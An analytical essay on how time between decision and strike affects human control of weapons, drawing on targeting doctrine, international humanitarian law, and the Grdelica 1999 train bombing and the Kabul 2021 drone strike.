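# Time and human control of weapons: from the command to the strike

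## The targeting cycle and its three time spans

Human control of a weapon is a person's ability to decide what the weapon strikes, when and where, and to change that decision while a change can still take effect. A rifle fired at close range hits almost as soon as the shooter decides to fire, but other weapons can take much longer. A bomb may fall for half a minute, an armed drone may circle for hours before it dives, and a mine can lie in the ground for years. In that time, the facts behind the order can change. The targeted vehicle may drive on, or soldiers may leave a house and the family that owns it may come home.

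The delay matters most for autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated them. Such a weapon has a target profile, a sensor pattern such as a radar signal or the shape of a vehicle, and applies force when its sensors detect a match. The person who activates it does not know exactly what it will strike, when it will strike, or what will be nearby. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades in narrow roles, mainly against incoming missiles. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes autonomy as adding distance in time, space and understanding between a decision and its consequences. According to the study, the distance in time could be hours, days,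 weeks or even months.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, places its duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack, not on the weapon. The rule of distinction allows them to attack only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimise civilian harm. It also requires them to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Each of these rules calls for a judgement about a particular moment. For example, an object is a military objective only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances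 ruling at the time", so a house occupied by enemy soldiers can lose that status when they leave.

### How a target becomes a strike

The last press of a button follows a long chain of decisions that soldiers call the targeting cycle. The cycle covers planning, then finding, fixing, tracking, selecting, engaging and assessing a target. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes the version NATO forces use, drawing on doctrine, targeting courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. Before the cycle starts, the North Atlantic Council, where the member states are represented, has to decide that the alliance will intervene, and it approves broad sets of targets such as air defences or supply depots. The six phases that follow overlap in practice, and staffs go back and forth between them.

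| Phase | What people settle in it |
|---|---|
| 1. Intent, objectives and guidance | The force commander turns political aims into military tasks and sets limits, among them limits on civilian harm |
| 2. Target development | Staffs analyse, check, validate and nominate targets; the commander approves a list in order of priority |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Planners match a weapon or a non-lethal means to each target and estimate the civilian harm |
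| 4. Commander's decision and assignment | The commander gives final approval and hands each target to air, land, sea or special forces |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | The assigned unit plans in detail, locates the target and strikes |
| 6. Assessment | Staffs examine the effect and the lawfulness of the strike and feed the result back into phase 1 |

These phases take very different amounts of time. Analyzing a whole target system in phase 2, such as an oil refinery and everything that depends on it, can take many months, and Ekelhof reports that planners prefer to begin in peacetime. By the time anybody nominates a target, some of the intelligence is old. Staff therefore check, in a separate step called vetting, whether the target still performs the function for which they chose it. Ekelhof warns that if they skip this step, forces may hit things they did not mean to hit and break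 the law in doing so. Time also weakens the estimate of civilian harm in phase 3, because staff have to forecast conditions at the moment of the strike.

The strike takes place in phase 5 and has its own sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A crew or a headquarters detects a possible target, establishes its position and identity, keeps it in view, chooses the means and obtains permission, strikes, and checks the result. Debate about autonomous weapons concentrates on this short period because this is when the weapon leaves the aircraft or launcher.

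How much time the earlier phases get depends on whether targeting is deliberate or dynamic. Deliberate targeting, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting*, applies when there is enough time to put the target into a plan, such as the order that assigns aircraft to missions. Dynamic targeting handles targets that staff identified too late for the plan or did not select in time, and it can also handle changes to planned targets. Australian doctrine used to call the two "planned" and "immediate", according to the Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting*, and the older terms are perhaps clearer. The two types differ in the time available, and *Annex 3-60* warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. A planner can schedule an attack on a moving target a day ahead, and a building can become an urgent target within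 minutes.

That difference affects how recent the identification must be. In a reservation attached to NATO's *Targeting AJP 3.9* (2016), the alliance's targeting doctrine, Italy holds that only dynamic targeting always requires positive identification of the target in phase 5, at the "fix" step. On that reading, a deliberate attack may rest on an identification from an earlier phase. This is sensible for a runway, but when a building matters only because of who is in it, the occupants could change between the identification and the strike.

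### What "meaningful human control" asks of a person

"Meaningful human control" is a disputed standard for how much a person must know, decide and be able to change when force is used. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on British policy by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. It was a major theme in May 2014, when states opened their talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon.

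Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper written with Article 36, derive the standard of meaningful human control from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without a clear grasp of what is going on, does not have control in a substantive sense. They concede that the word "meaningful" mainly marks the work that policymakers still have to do. They propose four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action, with the potential for timely intervention; and accountability.

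Horowitz and Scharre arrive at three requirements for meaningful human control. Operators must make informed and conscious decisions; they must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the action is lawful; and design, testing and training must give them effective control over the weapon. To show that the standard must not outlaw ordinary practice, they give the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot may have only seconds to decide, everything the pilot knows comes from sensors and processors, and a computer guides the missile. They still count this as meaningful control, so a short decision does not prove that control is missing. But the example is an easy case, because the target remains an enemy fighter throughout the missile's flight and usually has nobody next to it. Their conclusion would be much less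 secure if an operator had the same few seconds and the same screen to attack a target on a street.

The pilot's case lacks any comparison between how long the attack takes and how quickly its justification can lapse. Roff and Moyes come close to making this comparison when they write that a person must start the use of the technology "while the contextual information they are acting upon is still relevant". They use "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the setting. Other lists leave time out, including the six characteristics of human control that *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on military command and control, takes from the legal scholars Boutin and Woodcock. Among the six are an understanding of how the system works, explicit rules of engagement and precise mission components. The paper concludes that present army procedures,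 measured against these characteristics, give commanders acceptable though not absolute control.

Some military researchers would drop the phrase "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that control conflicts with autonomy in human teams as much as in machines, because a commander who delegates to a subordinate does not control that subordinate's every act. It proposes "meaningful human command" instead. The observation about delegation is right, but it applies less well to weapons. A commander can leave a lieutenant alone for hours partly because the lieutenant will notice a school bus and hold fire. With a weapon that reacts to a target profile, the commander can count on that only if somebody designed the profile to account for school buses.

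Writers also disagree about where in the cycle humans must exercise control. Ekelhof argues that they exercise it throughout, and that target selection, which most writers place in the weapon, happens largely in phase 2, when analysts work on target lists. Roff and Moyes argue that a human decision at the strategic or operational level cannot replace control over the individual attack, because the law requires judgement there. Boulanin and colleagues agree that involvement at earlier stages is no substitute for measures at the point of use. The second view is stronger on timing, because even careful work in March cannot establish who will be in a building in June. Ekelhof's emphasis on phase 2 still matters, though, because the last person in the chain inherits a list that took months to compile and may have only seconds to question it, so a mistake made in that phase will often go uncorrected.

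### Delay, change and permission

Three quantities make these arguments easier to test. The *command-to-effect delay* is the time from the last human decision to apply force until the force takes effect. The *rate of change* is how fast the facts that justified the attack can stop being true; technical writers call this the dynamics of the task. It can also be expressed as a time span, since a change that happens 0.1 times an hour happens on average once every ten hours. The *authorisation window* is the period during which a weapon may apply force under one human permission.

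Devitt (2021) argues in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that control over any projectile depends on the time between the decision and its outcome, and on the uncertainties that can intervene in that period. Her example is an expert archer who senses the shifting wind and shoots during a lull. The archer cannot shorten the arrow's flight and so picks a moment when little is likely to change.

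For a bomb aimed at one building, the window and the delay are nearly the same, because the permission covers a single strike at a time the crew can calculate. For a weapon that waits for its target, they can be very different. If the permission holds for nine hours, the delay can be anywhere from one minute to almost nine hours, and nobody knows how long it will be when giving the permission. If the weapon may strike several times, each strike has its own delay, measured from the same decision.

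The last decision is not always obvious. Boulanin and colleagues build on a scale by Amoroso and colleagues with four arrangements: a person deliberates about each target before any force is used, picks from a list the system provides, approves a target the system has selected, or can only veto while the system proceeds. In the first three, time is measured from the person's choice, provided that the person really made one. If the person approves targets without really deciding, the last genuine decision was made earlier, by whoever set the criteria. Under a veto, time should be measured from activation. A supervisor's silence counts as a decision only if the supervisor had the relevant information and enough time to object.

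Suppose a vehicle travels at 60 km/h and a weapon takes 30 seconds to reach it. The vehicle covers about 500 metres in that time. An unguided bomb aimed at its old position would hit an empty road, missing the target but possibly harming no one. A guided weapon can follow the vehicle, but the legal problem of the risk to bystanders remains. If the crew had checked for bystanders within 50 metres of the vehicle, it would leave that area after three seconds, and the weapon would explode half a kilometre away, in surroundings that nobody may have assessed.

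In a second invented case, the target stays still and the danger is that a civilian walks up to it. If civilians enter the area independently of one another, at a constant average rate of *r* arrivals an hour, the chance that at least one arrives within *T* hours is 1 − exp(−*rT*). The table gives this chance for a remote track with 0.1 arrivals an hour and a village street with 6.

| Time since the last check | Remote track (0.1 an hour) | Village street (6 an hour) |
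|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | about 0.08% | 4.9% |
| 10 minutes | 1.7% | 63% |
| 2 hours | 18% | over 99.9% |
| 9 hours | 59% | practically certain |

The risk depends only on the product *rT*, so half a minute on the street carries the same risk, 4.9%, as half an hour on the track. Someone who knows only that a weapon has a delay of 30 seconds, or only that a permission lasts two hours, therefore knows very little about whether a person controls the result. A single maximum delay for all circumstances would be too strict for the track and too lax for the street.

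The formula assumes that the area is empty at the start, and it counts every arrival, even if the visitor leaves before the strike. Its worst assumption is that people arrive at a constant rate. An average of 0.1 arrivals an hour comes to 2.4 a day, but these might all happen around seven in the morning, when a workshop opens. In that case, a two-hour permission ending at three at night carries almost no risk, rather than the 18% shown in the table, and a 30-second attack at seven carries far more than 0.08%. People's movements follow prayers, school hours, market days and curfews. People also arrive in groups, and may run towards a first explosion. A planner who knows the timetable can choose a safe hour, but relying on the average alone can greatly overestimate or underestimate the risk.

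The rate also depends on which fact justifies the attack. A warship or an incoming missile is military by its nature, and Boulanin and colleagues accept that a user may in some circumstances assume that it will stay so while the weapon operates. A bridge is a target only because of its use or location. They argue that the assumption cannot hold for such targets throughout the operation unless somebody controls the surroundings in real time. It is even harder to make such an assumption about people, since a soldier can surrender in a moment. The same attack can therefore have several rates, such as a rate close to zero for the nature of the target and a high rate for the presence of people near it.

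It is not always best to decide as late as possible. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes prior control, which a person exercises before the moral problem arises, from real-time control, exercised while it arises. Real-time control can draw on all the current information but may leave no time to think, while prior control leaves time to think but requires the person to partly guess the situation. The paper recommends settling as much as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. Its two naval examples show the limits of deciding in advance. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that somebody made when it left the ship. An intelligent mine that explodes when it recognises a certain acoustic signature has a much less exact description of its target, and van Diggelen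 and colleagues find it hard to say whether the mine still only executes a human choice. The longer the mine stays in place, the more ships that could match the description may pass it.

### The last point of recall

A person can make a late adjustment only until the last point of recall, the latest moment when they can still stop or divert the weapon. This point always comes before impact, often earlier than one would expect.

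In a third invented case a missile flies for 40 seconds. To miss the target area safely, it must receive and act on a recall at least 8 seconds before impact, that is, by second 32. The radio link takes 2 seconds in all, one to bring the picture to the operator and one to carry the command back. The operator needs 6 seconds to notice the change, understand it and act. Counting backwards, the command must leave by second 31 and the picture must reach the operator by second 25, so the change itself must happen by second 24. Whatever happens in the last 16 seconds, nobody can correct it:

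8 s (recall before impact) + 2 s (link) + 6 s (operator) = 16 s.

These 16 seconds do not shrink when the flight gets shorter. On a missile with the same equipment and a flight of 15 seconds, recall would always come too late for anything seen after launch. Recall is more useful the longer the weapon is under way. For a weapon with permission for nine hours on the remote track, with no view of the area and no means of recall, the chance that somebody has arrived by the end is 59%. If an operator watches throughout and can recall the weapon, only arrivals in the last 16 seconds come too late for correction, and their probability is about 0.04%. On the village street it is 2.6%, and the vehicle at 60 km/h covers some 270 metres in that time, so even a very good recall system cannot correct for everything when the scene changes quickly.

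The length of a permission matters less than how much can change after the last moment when a person could use what they know to alter the outcome. Recall can cut the time for such changes from nine hours to 15 seconds. This calculation assumes that the operator is awake, is looking at the right screen, sees the arrival on it and has a working link.

### Six features of the system

Whether those assumptions hold depends on the equipment and on the limits that people set before launch. Horowitz and Scharre define the weapon system as the munition together with the launching platform, the sensors, the targeting process and the communication links, which may be spread across several machines.

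The sensors have to register the fact that would change the decision. A radar display shows an object's position and speed in abstract form, which may be all an operator needs against a missile, but it will not show a child in the back of a car. Video may show the child, but not a family indoors. If the sensor cannot register the change, the operator's reaction time is irrelevant, and the delay runs from the last time somebody had better information.

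The link carries the picture to the user and the command to the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues define its latency as the delay between when the user makes a decision and when the weapon executes it, and say it ranges from milliseconds to minutes. A latency of two minutes would be three times as long as the 40-second flight. An enemy can also jam the link. Boulanin and colleagues advise users who face such an enemy to plan for losing the link and to rely more on limits that work without it.

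Recall requires a weapon that can physically abort, turn away or disarm itself, and somebody with the authority to order this. Where events move too fast for a person to intervene, Roff and Moyes would let another system or process do so instead. Devitt considers a projectile that breaks off by itself when a child walks into the targeted building, which seems plainly good, and then asks about one that computes, faster than anyone could think, which corner of the building to hit so as to do less harm. The difference matters for control because a weapon that breaks off does less than a person permitted, while one that selects a new aiming point applies force where nobody decided to apply it, even if the result is better.

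Automatic expiry ends the permission at a set time or at the edge of a set area, after which the weapon switches off, returns or destroys itself. It needs neither a link nor an attentive operator, so it suits long windows. In the table's terms, shortening the expiry from nine hours to two lowers the risk on the remote track from 59% to 18%. However, it does not respond to changes that happen before the permission ends, such as one in the fifth minute.

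The more strikes one permission covers, the more often the same human judgement is reused. Each further strike relies on older facts, and the first strike has already changed the scene. Roff and Moyes conclude that an autonomous weapon must not go from one attack to the next without a new human order. They also admit that a single attack may include several applications of force against several objects, and that nobody has fixed how far apart in space or time these may be. Lawyers also disagree about when an attack by such a weapon begins. A limit on the number of strikes is therefore easier to check than a limit on the number of "attacks".

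How well an operator can use the 6 seconds in the recall example depends on the interface. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, cites an old concern that time pressure may make human oversight of military AI more formal than meaningful, but did not measure this itself. Boulanin and colleagues collect more specific evidence on supervision, which shows that attention fades and that operators watch a system less closely the more reliable they believe it to be. Displays can help a little, for instance by indicating how accurate a piece of information is likely to be, and so can more staff. Boulanin and colleagues reproduce a formula by Murphy and Burke under which safe staffing requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. Ten drones with one payload each would therefore need 21 people. An operator supervising all ten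 alone would have to notice the change on the right one of ten screens before the 6 seconds could begin.

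## Bombs and missiles already on their way: Grdelica 1999 and Kabul 2021

When a crew bombs a building that somebody has already chosen, the only problem for human control is the delay before the bomb lands, whereas with a weapon that looks for its own target after launch, people also can't be sure what it will select. Control over the bomb then depends on whether anybody would notice a change during that delay and could still act on it.

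### An F-16 over a military compound

Ekelhof describes a routine mission of this kind in *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. An F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound at night, in thick cloud and heavy rain, using JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves by GPS to preloaded coordinates. Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates and exact aim points, an estimate of the civilian harm, a recommended mix of weapons and the weather forecast. Staff at a higher headquarters, including intelligence personnel, legal advisers and the commander, have already vetted and approved the target. They rate the risk to civilians as low, as long as the crew follows their measures for limiting it.

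The pilot goes through the usual steps from find to assess, but most of them amount to flying the aircraft. To find the target, the pilot flies to the area within the bomb's range of it. To fix the target, a pilot would normally confirm its identity with a sensor, but typically does not in this weather. Tracking takes no effort because the target is a building. Because the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may well have permission to strike without asking again. The computer suggests the best moment for release, and the pilot presses the switch (pilots call this "pickling"). The bomb then calculates its position from satellite signals and steers to the coordinates. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or analyses the law, and afterwards can often report only that the bomb hit.

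Until the release, a headquarters with new information could radio the pilot to bring the bombs home. A standard JDAM has no data link, so it cannot be recalled after release, perhaps half a minute before impact. The age of the information behind the strike is a bigger problem than that half minute. The pilot knows only what the staff knew about the compound when they approved it, and their last look may have been many hours earlier. If guards had brought forty prisoners into the compound at dusk, the pilot could not have noticed.

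Ekelhof concludes that whether the pilot exercises meaningful human control may be the wrong question. Other people made the main decisions earlier in the cycle, so she speaks of distributed control and would ask instead whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical targeting decisions. Her description of this mission is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how distributed control can deal with a late change. The law has a separate rule for such changes.

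### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for international armed conflicts, lists the precautions an attacker must take. Paragraph 2(b) requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the objective is not a military one or has special protection, or that the attack would breach the rule of proportionality. The arrival of a civilian therefore does not automatically require anyone to stop the attack, because the expected harm must be excessive. Paragraph 2(a) applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but 2(b) does not specify who must act. It is most naturally read as binding whoever is able to stop the attack, including a pilot who had no part in choosing the target.

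The word "feasible" appears in the duty to verify targets in 2(a), but not in 2(b). The ICRC's study of customary law does use it for the duty in 2(b), which it words as a duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that it understood "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military.

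What is practically possible after release depends mostly on the weapon's design. Nobody can stop or redirect a JDAM in the air, although the duty still applies to the next bomb on the same aircraft. A laser-guided weapon flies towards a spot of laser light on the target, so whoever controls the laser can steer the weapon away by moving the spot. Some other weapons send back video and accept steering commands. With both kinds, the duty continues during the flight until the weapon can no longer turn far enough to make a difference.

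A rough calculation shows how late a bomb can still be diverted. Suppose it must land 100 metres from its aim point to spare the people there. Under a constant sideways acceleration *a*, it moves ½*at*² off its course in *t* seconds. If it starts to turn seven seconds before impact, it needs about 4 m/s², less than half the acceleration of gravity. With three seconds left it needs a little over twice gravity, and with one second left about twenty times gravity, far more than a guided bomb can manage. The diverted bomb will still explode somewhere, so the crew should have picked an empty place beforehand.

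Awkwardly, this reading means that an attacker who uses weapons without a link has fewer duties once the weapons are in the air. Paragraph 2(a) partly addresses this because it also requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapons and methods. If planners expect people to come and go around a target, they may have to choose a weapon that the crew can still divert.

### The railway bridge at Grdelica

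On 12 April 1999, during its air campaign against Yugoslavia, NATO attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia and hit a passenger train. The prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, had a committee examine the campaign, and the committee's report quotes NATO's explanation of the attack at length.

NATO attacked the railway bridge at Grdelica at about 11.40 in the morning. It regarded the line as a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. While the first bomb was in flight, a five-carriage train from Belgrade came onto the bridge, and the bomb cut its second passenger coach in half. The person controlling the weapon saw that the bridge was still standing, chose a new aim point at the other end and launched a second bomb, which also hit parts of the train. The attack killed at least ten people and injured at least fifteen.

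The committee gives no time of flight, and official descriptions of the weapon differ. The committee refers to laser-guided bombs. John Hamre, the US deputy defense secretary, described an electro-optically guided bomb, and General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, described a missile launched from many miles away. A bomb dropped from 15,000 feet, NATO's minimum altitude for part of the campaign, would fall for about 30 seconds without air resistance. A missile covering ten miles at close to the speed of sound would take about 50 seconds. By these estimates, the flight probably lasted half a minute or more.

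The dispute is about the last moments of the bomb's flight. Clark told reporters the next day that the pilot had been staring at the aim point on a screen about five inches wide. He said that with "less than a second to go", the pilot caught a flash of movement, which was the train, and could no longer "dump" the bomb. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who sent the tribunal a long technical report, questioned the speed of the cockpit video NATO had released and argued that the real reaction time had been much longer. He also thought that the aircraft was an F-15E, in which a second crew member controls the weapons, and that this officer had aimed at the train on purpose.

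The video did run too fast, as the German newspaper *Frankfurter Rundschau* reported on 6 January 2000. According to Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?*, the newspaper put the speed at three times normal. The World Socialist Web Site (2000) took the newspaper's report as proof that NATO had falsified its recordings. NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, told Amnesty that the tapes were sped up for analysts because they had so much to review each day.

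The committee reviewed Wenz's frames and reached a different conclusion about intent. The cross hairs stay on the bridge throughout, and the train comes into view only after the bomb is in flight. The committee wrote that even on Wenz's estimate, the controller probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react, in a fast aircraft and with several other tasks to do.

"Less than a second" and "less than seven or eight" could both be right. Clark was describing when the pilot noticed the train, while Wenz and the committee were estimating how long somebody had to react. A person concentrating on a cross hair can easily miss something at the edge of a small screen for several seconds. If that happened, the train was visible early enough for a moderate turn, but the controller noticed it too late for any turn to help. The speed of the tape does not by itself explain Clark's figure, because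 seven seconds of flight shown at three times normal speed still last a little over two seconds on the screen. The committee also saw the aim point drop by a couple of feet in the last few seconds. If a steering command caused this, the controller could still influence the bomb at that stage.

A wider view would probably have helped more than a faster reaction. According to Wenz, the bridge was 50 metres long. At an assumed 70 km/h, a train covers almost 600 metres in 30 seconds, so at launch it would have been far outside an image showing only the bridge. Someone watching the track would have had most of the weapon's flight to give a warning.

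The second bomb is harder to defend, and the dispute about seconds doesn't affect that judgement. The aircraft had to circle back, and by then the pilot knew that the first bomb had hit a train. Clark said the pilot still believed he had to accomplish his mission. He therefore aimed at the end of the bridge away from where the train had come, but smoke and cloud hid that the train had slid forward. Two ordinary passenger coaches would fill the bridge's 50 metres, which left hardly any aim point clear of a five-carriage train, although Clark described the bridge as "relatively long". It was a fixed target, and Clark gave no reason why the pilot had to destroy it on that pass rather than an hour later.

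The committee's members disagreed on whether the second attack showed an element of recklessness, but they agreed that the incident did not meet their criteria for an investigation. They were deciding whether to recommend a criminal investigation, a narrower question than whether the crew should have suspended the attack. Amnesty, quoted in Wikipedia's *Grdelica train bombing*, directly applied the duty to suspend and found that the attack appeared to have violated Article 57.

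Two days later NATO did suspend an attack, but too late for most of the victims. Pilots flying at 15,000 feet had mistaken civilian vehicles for a military convoy and bombed them on the roads around Djakovica in Kosovo, killing some 70 to 75 people. The ICTY committee credits the crews with stopping as soon as they became aware of civilians, but its own chronology suggests a slower response. One crew verified a convoy as military at 12.16 and bombed it at 12.19. Between 12.35 and 12.45 an F-16 dropped three more bombs. At about 12.40 somebody expressed doubt, because Serb convoys were not usually that large. The order to suspend attacks until the target could be verified came some twenty minutes later, at around 13.00. A bomb dropped from 15,000 feet takes about half a minute to fall.

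### The white Corolla in Kabul

The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 came after eight hours of observation and killed ten civilians. US forces were leaving Afghanistan, and three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 of their troops and more than a hundred Afghans at the airport. Intelligence reports indicated that the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla. As many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that the Americans linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, when a white Corolla drove up. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of U.S. Central Command, set out the timeline at a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021).

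| Local time | Movements of the car |
|---|---|
| 8.52 | Arrives at the suspected compound, where two men collect a bag |
| 9.05 | Picks up a third man, who is carrying a bag |
| 9.35 | Arrives at a second compound, which includes the office of an American aid group |
| 11.19 | Three men unload bags and jugs; the car leaves at 11.22 |
| 12.11 | Stops at an office building until 1.27 |
| 2.00 | Returns to the aid group's compound, where men load the boot with what analysts take for explosives; leaves at 3.47 |
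| 4.11 to 4.39 | Drops off three passengers at separate stops |
| 4.51 | Backs into a walled courtyard about three kilometres from the airport |
| 4.53 | A single Hellfire missile hits it |

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for the aid group. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) reports that he had spent the day fetching his employer's laptop, driving colleagues and filling water canisters for his family. Khan's newspaper, the *New York Times*, obtained 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's investigation by suing for them. The pages show that analysts fitted each new fact to what they already believed. They thought one package contained explosives because of its "careful handling and size", and they interpreted his stops around the city as an "erratic route" meant to avoid cameras.

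The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, conducted a second review that drew on interviews with 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. The full report is classified. The public summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2021; CIVCAS means "civilian casualties"), attributes the deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Said found no violation of the law of war.

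The strike team watched the car for eight hours but learned very little about the courtyard. According to Central Command, they could see the courtyard with the car inside for about two minutes, although ABC30's *US military admits it killed 10 civilians* gives up to four or five. McKenzie explained that they fired then because the car was standing still and they wanted to reduce the danger to civilians. They had also set the missile to explode inside the car. Khan adds that they expected the walls to protect people in the street. These choices were sensible for the car. But the courtyard belonged to Ahmadi's family home, and when a man comes home in the late afternoon, children are likely to come out to meet him. The number of people around the parked car could therefore change within seconds.

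Children were visible on the video before the launch. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike that killed 10* reports Said's finding that the footage showed one child in the compound two minutes before launch and that nobody noticed. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* recounts that Said told the *New York Times* four adults and two children were visible nine seconds before launch. The strike team had reported two men. Said thought the children were easy to miss unless somebody was looking for them. That may be fair to the individuals on duty, but it is a serious criticism of the arrangement, because somebody should have been assigned to look for children before a strike on a house.

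The published times do not quite match. If the car arrived at 4.51, the missile hit at 4.53 and a child appeared two minutes before launch, there is almost no time left for the missile's flight. Said spoke of "about the two-minute point", according to KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, and McKenzie gave whole minutes, so rounding may explain the discrepancy. The drones may also have had the courtyard in view before the car drove in.

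Recalling the missile could have mattered only after its launch. According to three people familiar with the events, cited by Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*, the CIA warned just after the launch that civilians were probably in the area and that children might be inside the car. The missile hit seconds later. Khan confirmed that a CIA drone had observed children moments before impact, but found no mention of this in the military's documents.

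Hellfires fired from Reapers normally follow a laser, so a crew can in principle steer one away. The Defense Department's summary does not include whether this crew could have done so, or how many seconds were left. With only seconds to go, the warning very probably could not have got from the CIA to the strike cell, which the defence publisher Janes locates in Qatar, and then to whoever controlled the laser before the missile was too close to turn. If anybody had noticed the children two minutes before launch, or even nine seconds before, the crew could have held fire without needing a recall system.

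They may also have had more time than they thought. One interviewee told Central Command's investigators that, once the car was in the courtyard, new intelligence indicated that the airport attack had been postponed until the next day, but the team was worried about losing the target. McKenzie insisted that this was "not a rushed strike", but also said that his forces had lacked "the luxury of time" to establish the pattern of life, meaning who normally comes and goes at a place. Both statements are true if the first refers to the car and the second to the house. Waiting was risky, because at 50 km/h the car could have reached the airport in under four minutes, and a missile fired at it on the road might have killed passers-by. Still, the team had followed the car across Kabul all day, and would probably have seen a family if it had watched the courtyard for another ten minutes.

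### Early planning and late changes

These cases support Ekelhof's argument more than one might expect. The worst mistake in Kabul, taking Ahmadi for an attacker, began at 8.52 in the morning. Said told reporters that the military never tracked the Corolla that the intelligence may have been about. He recommended a "red team" to argue against the prevailing interpretation, a job that takes hours rather than seconds. At Grdelica, too, planners could have foreseen a passenger train on a railway line in the late morning. They could have checked the timetable, though it may have been unreliable in wartime, attacked at night, or arranged for somebody to watch the track.

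CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. The people pulling the trigger made these mistakes, so requiring a person to pull it would not have prevented them. From 2009 the international force did more preparation, including studies of the pattern of life. CNA's analysis suggests that civilian casualties fell as a result, with no apparent harm to the missions. CNA concludes that human control of autonomous weapons will also work best over the entire targeting process. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel arguably carry out 85 to 90 per cent of targeting.

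However, CNA's evidence shows that preparation reduces mistakes about who people are and what they normally do, not that it can deal with a child who walks into a courtyard two minutes before launch. No planner had assessed that house, because it became part of the attack only when the car turned in at 4.51. In her ICRC post, Ekelhof accepts that the pilot's role in ensuring legal compliance may be very different in dynamic targeting, where the target was not on the plan. Yet she reports that pilots on such missions receive only the information they need to strike effectively, and sometimes do not know what type of target they are attacking. If so, control can be weak during both planning and the strike, because there is little preparation and the pilot knows little about the target.

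When control is spread across several people and places, so is knowledge, and bringing that knowledge together takes time. In Kabul the commander at the airport, General Christopher Donahue, approved the launch, the strike cell was in Qatar, and the observers who recognised children worked for a separate agency, the CIA. Article 57 does not specify who must be aware that an attack is unlawful for this to count as "apparent". If the CIA's knowledge counts, the duty to cancel arose while the missile was in the air. If only the crew's knowledge counts, the duty may never have arisen, and poor communications would then reduce an armed force's legal obligations. The first reading seems to me the better standard for the organisation, though it would be unfair to blame the crew for a warning that did not reach them.

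Planners cannot predict every late change, but they decide how much anybody can do about one. They choose whether the crew can divert the weapon, and whether to have a narrow view of the aim point or a view of everything around it. They can assign somebody to look only for civilians, let that person stop the attack without asking a superior, and pick an empty field for a diverted bomb. Ekelhof is right that people make these choices long before the pilot presses the switch, but approving a target gives nobody control over late changes unless somebody has also made these arrangements. In her F-16 example, nobody can see the compound or divert the bomb. That is defensible for an isolated military site on a rainy night, but it would not be for a house where a family lives, even with the same bomb and weather.

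## Air defence with seconds to decide: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air defence crews have less choice about timing than the strike team in Kabul had. The speed of an incoming missile and the distance at which radar first detects it determine how long they have to think before it hits. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, trace how that time shrank. In the Second World War, naval gunners followed enemy aircraft by hand, using sights that corrected for the target's movement. Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles made this too slow. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying missiles, and navies later bought guns that find, track and fire at such missiles automatically. One of these, the American Phalanx, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty states have bought it.

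In a modern system, radar detects an object and measures its course and speed. A computer compares these with stored target profiles and with the flight paths of known aircraft. Many systems also send an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a coded radio question that friendly aircraft answer automatically. If the object counts as a threat, the computer ranks it against any others, and a launcher fires, either automatically or after a person approves.

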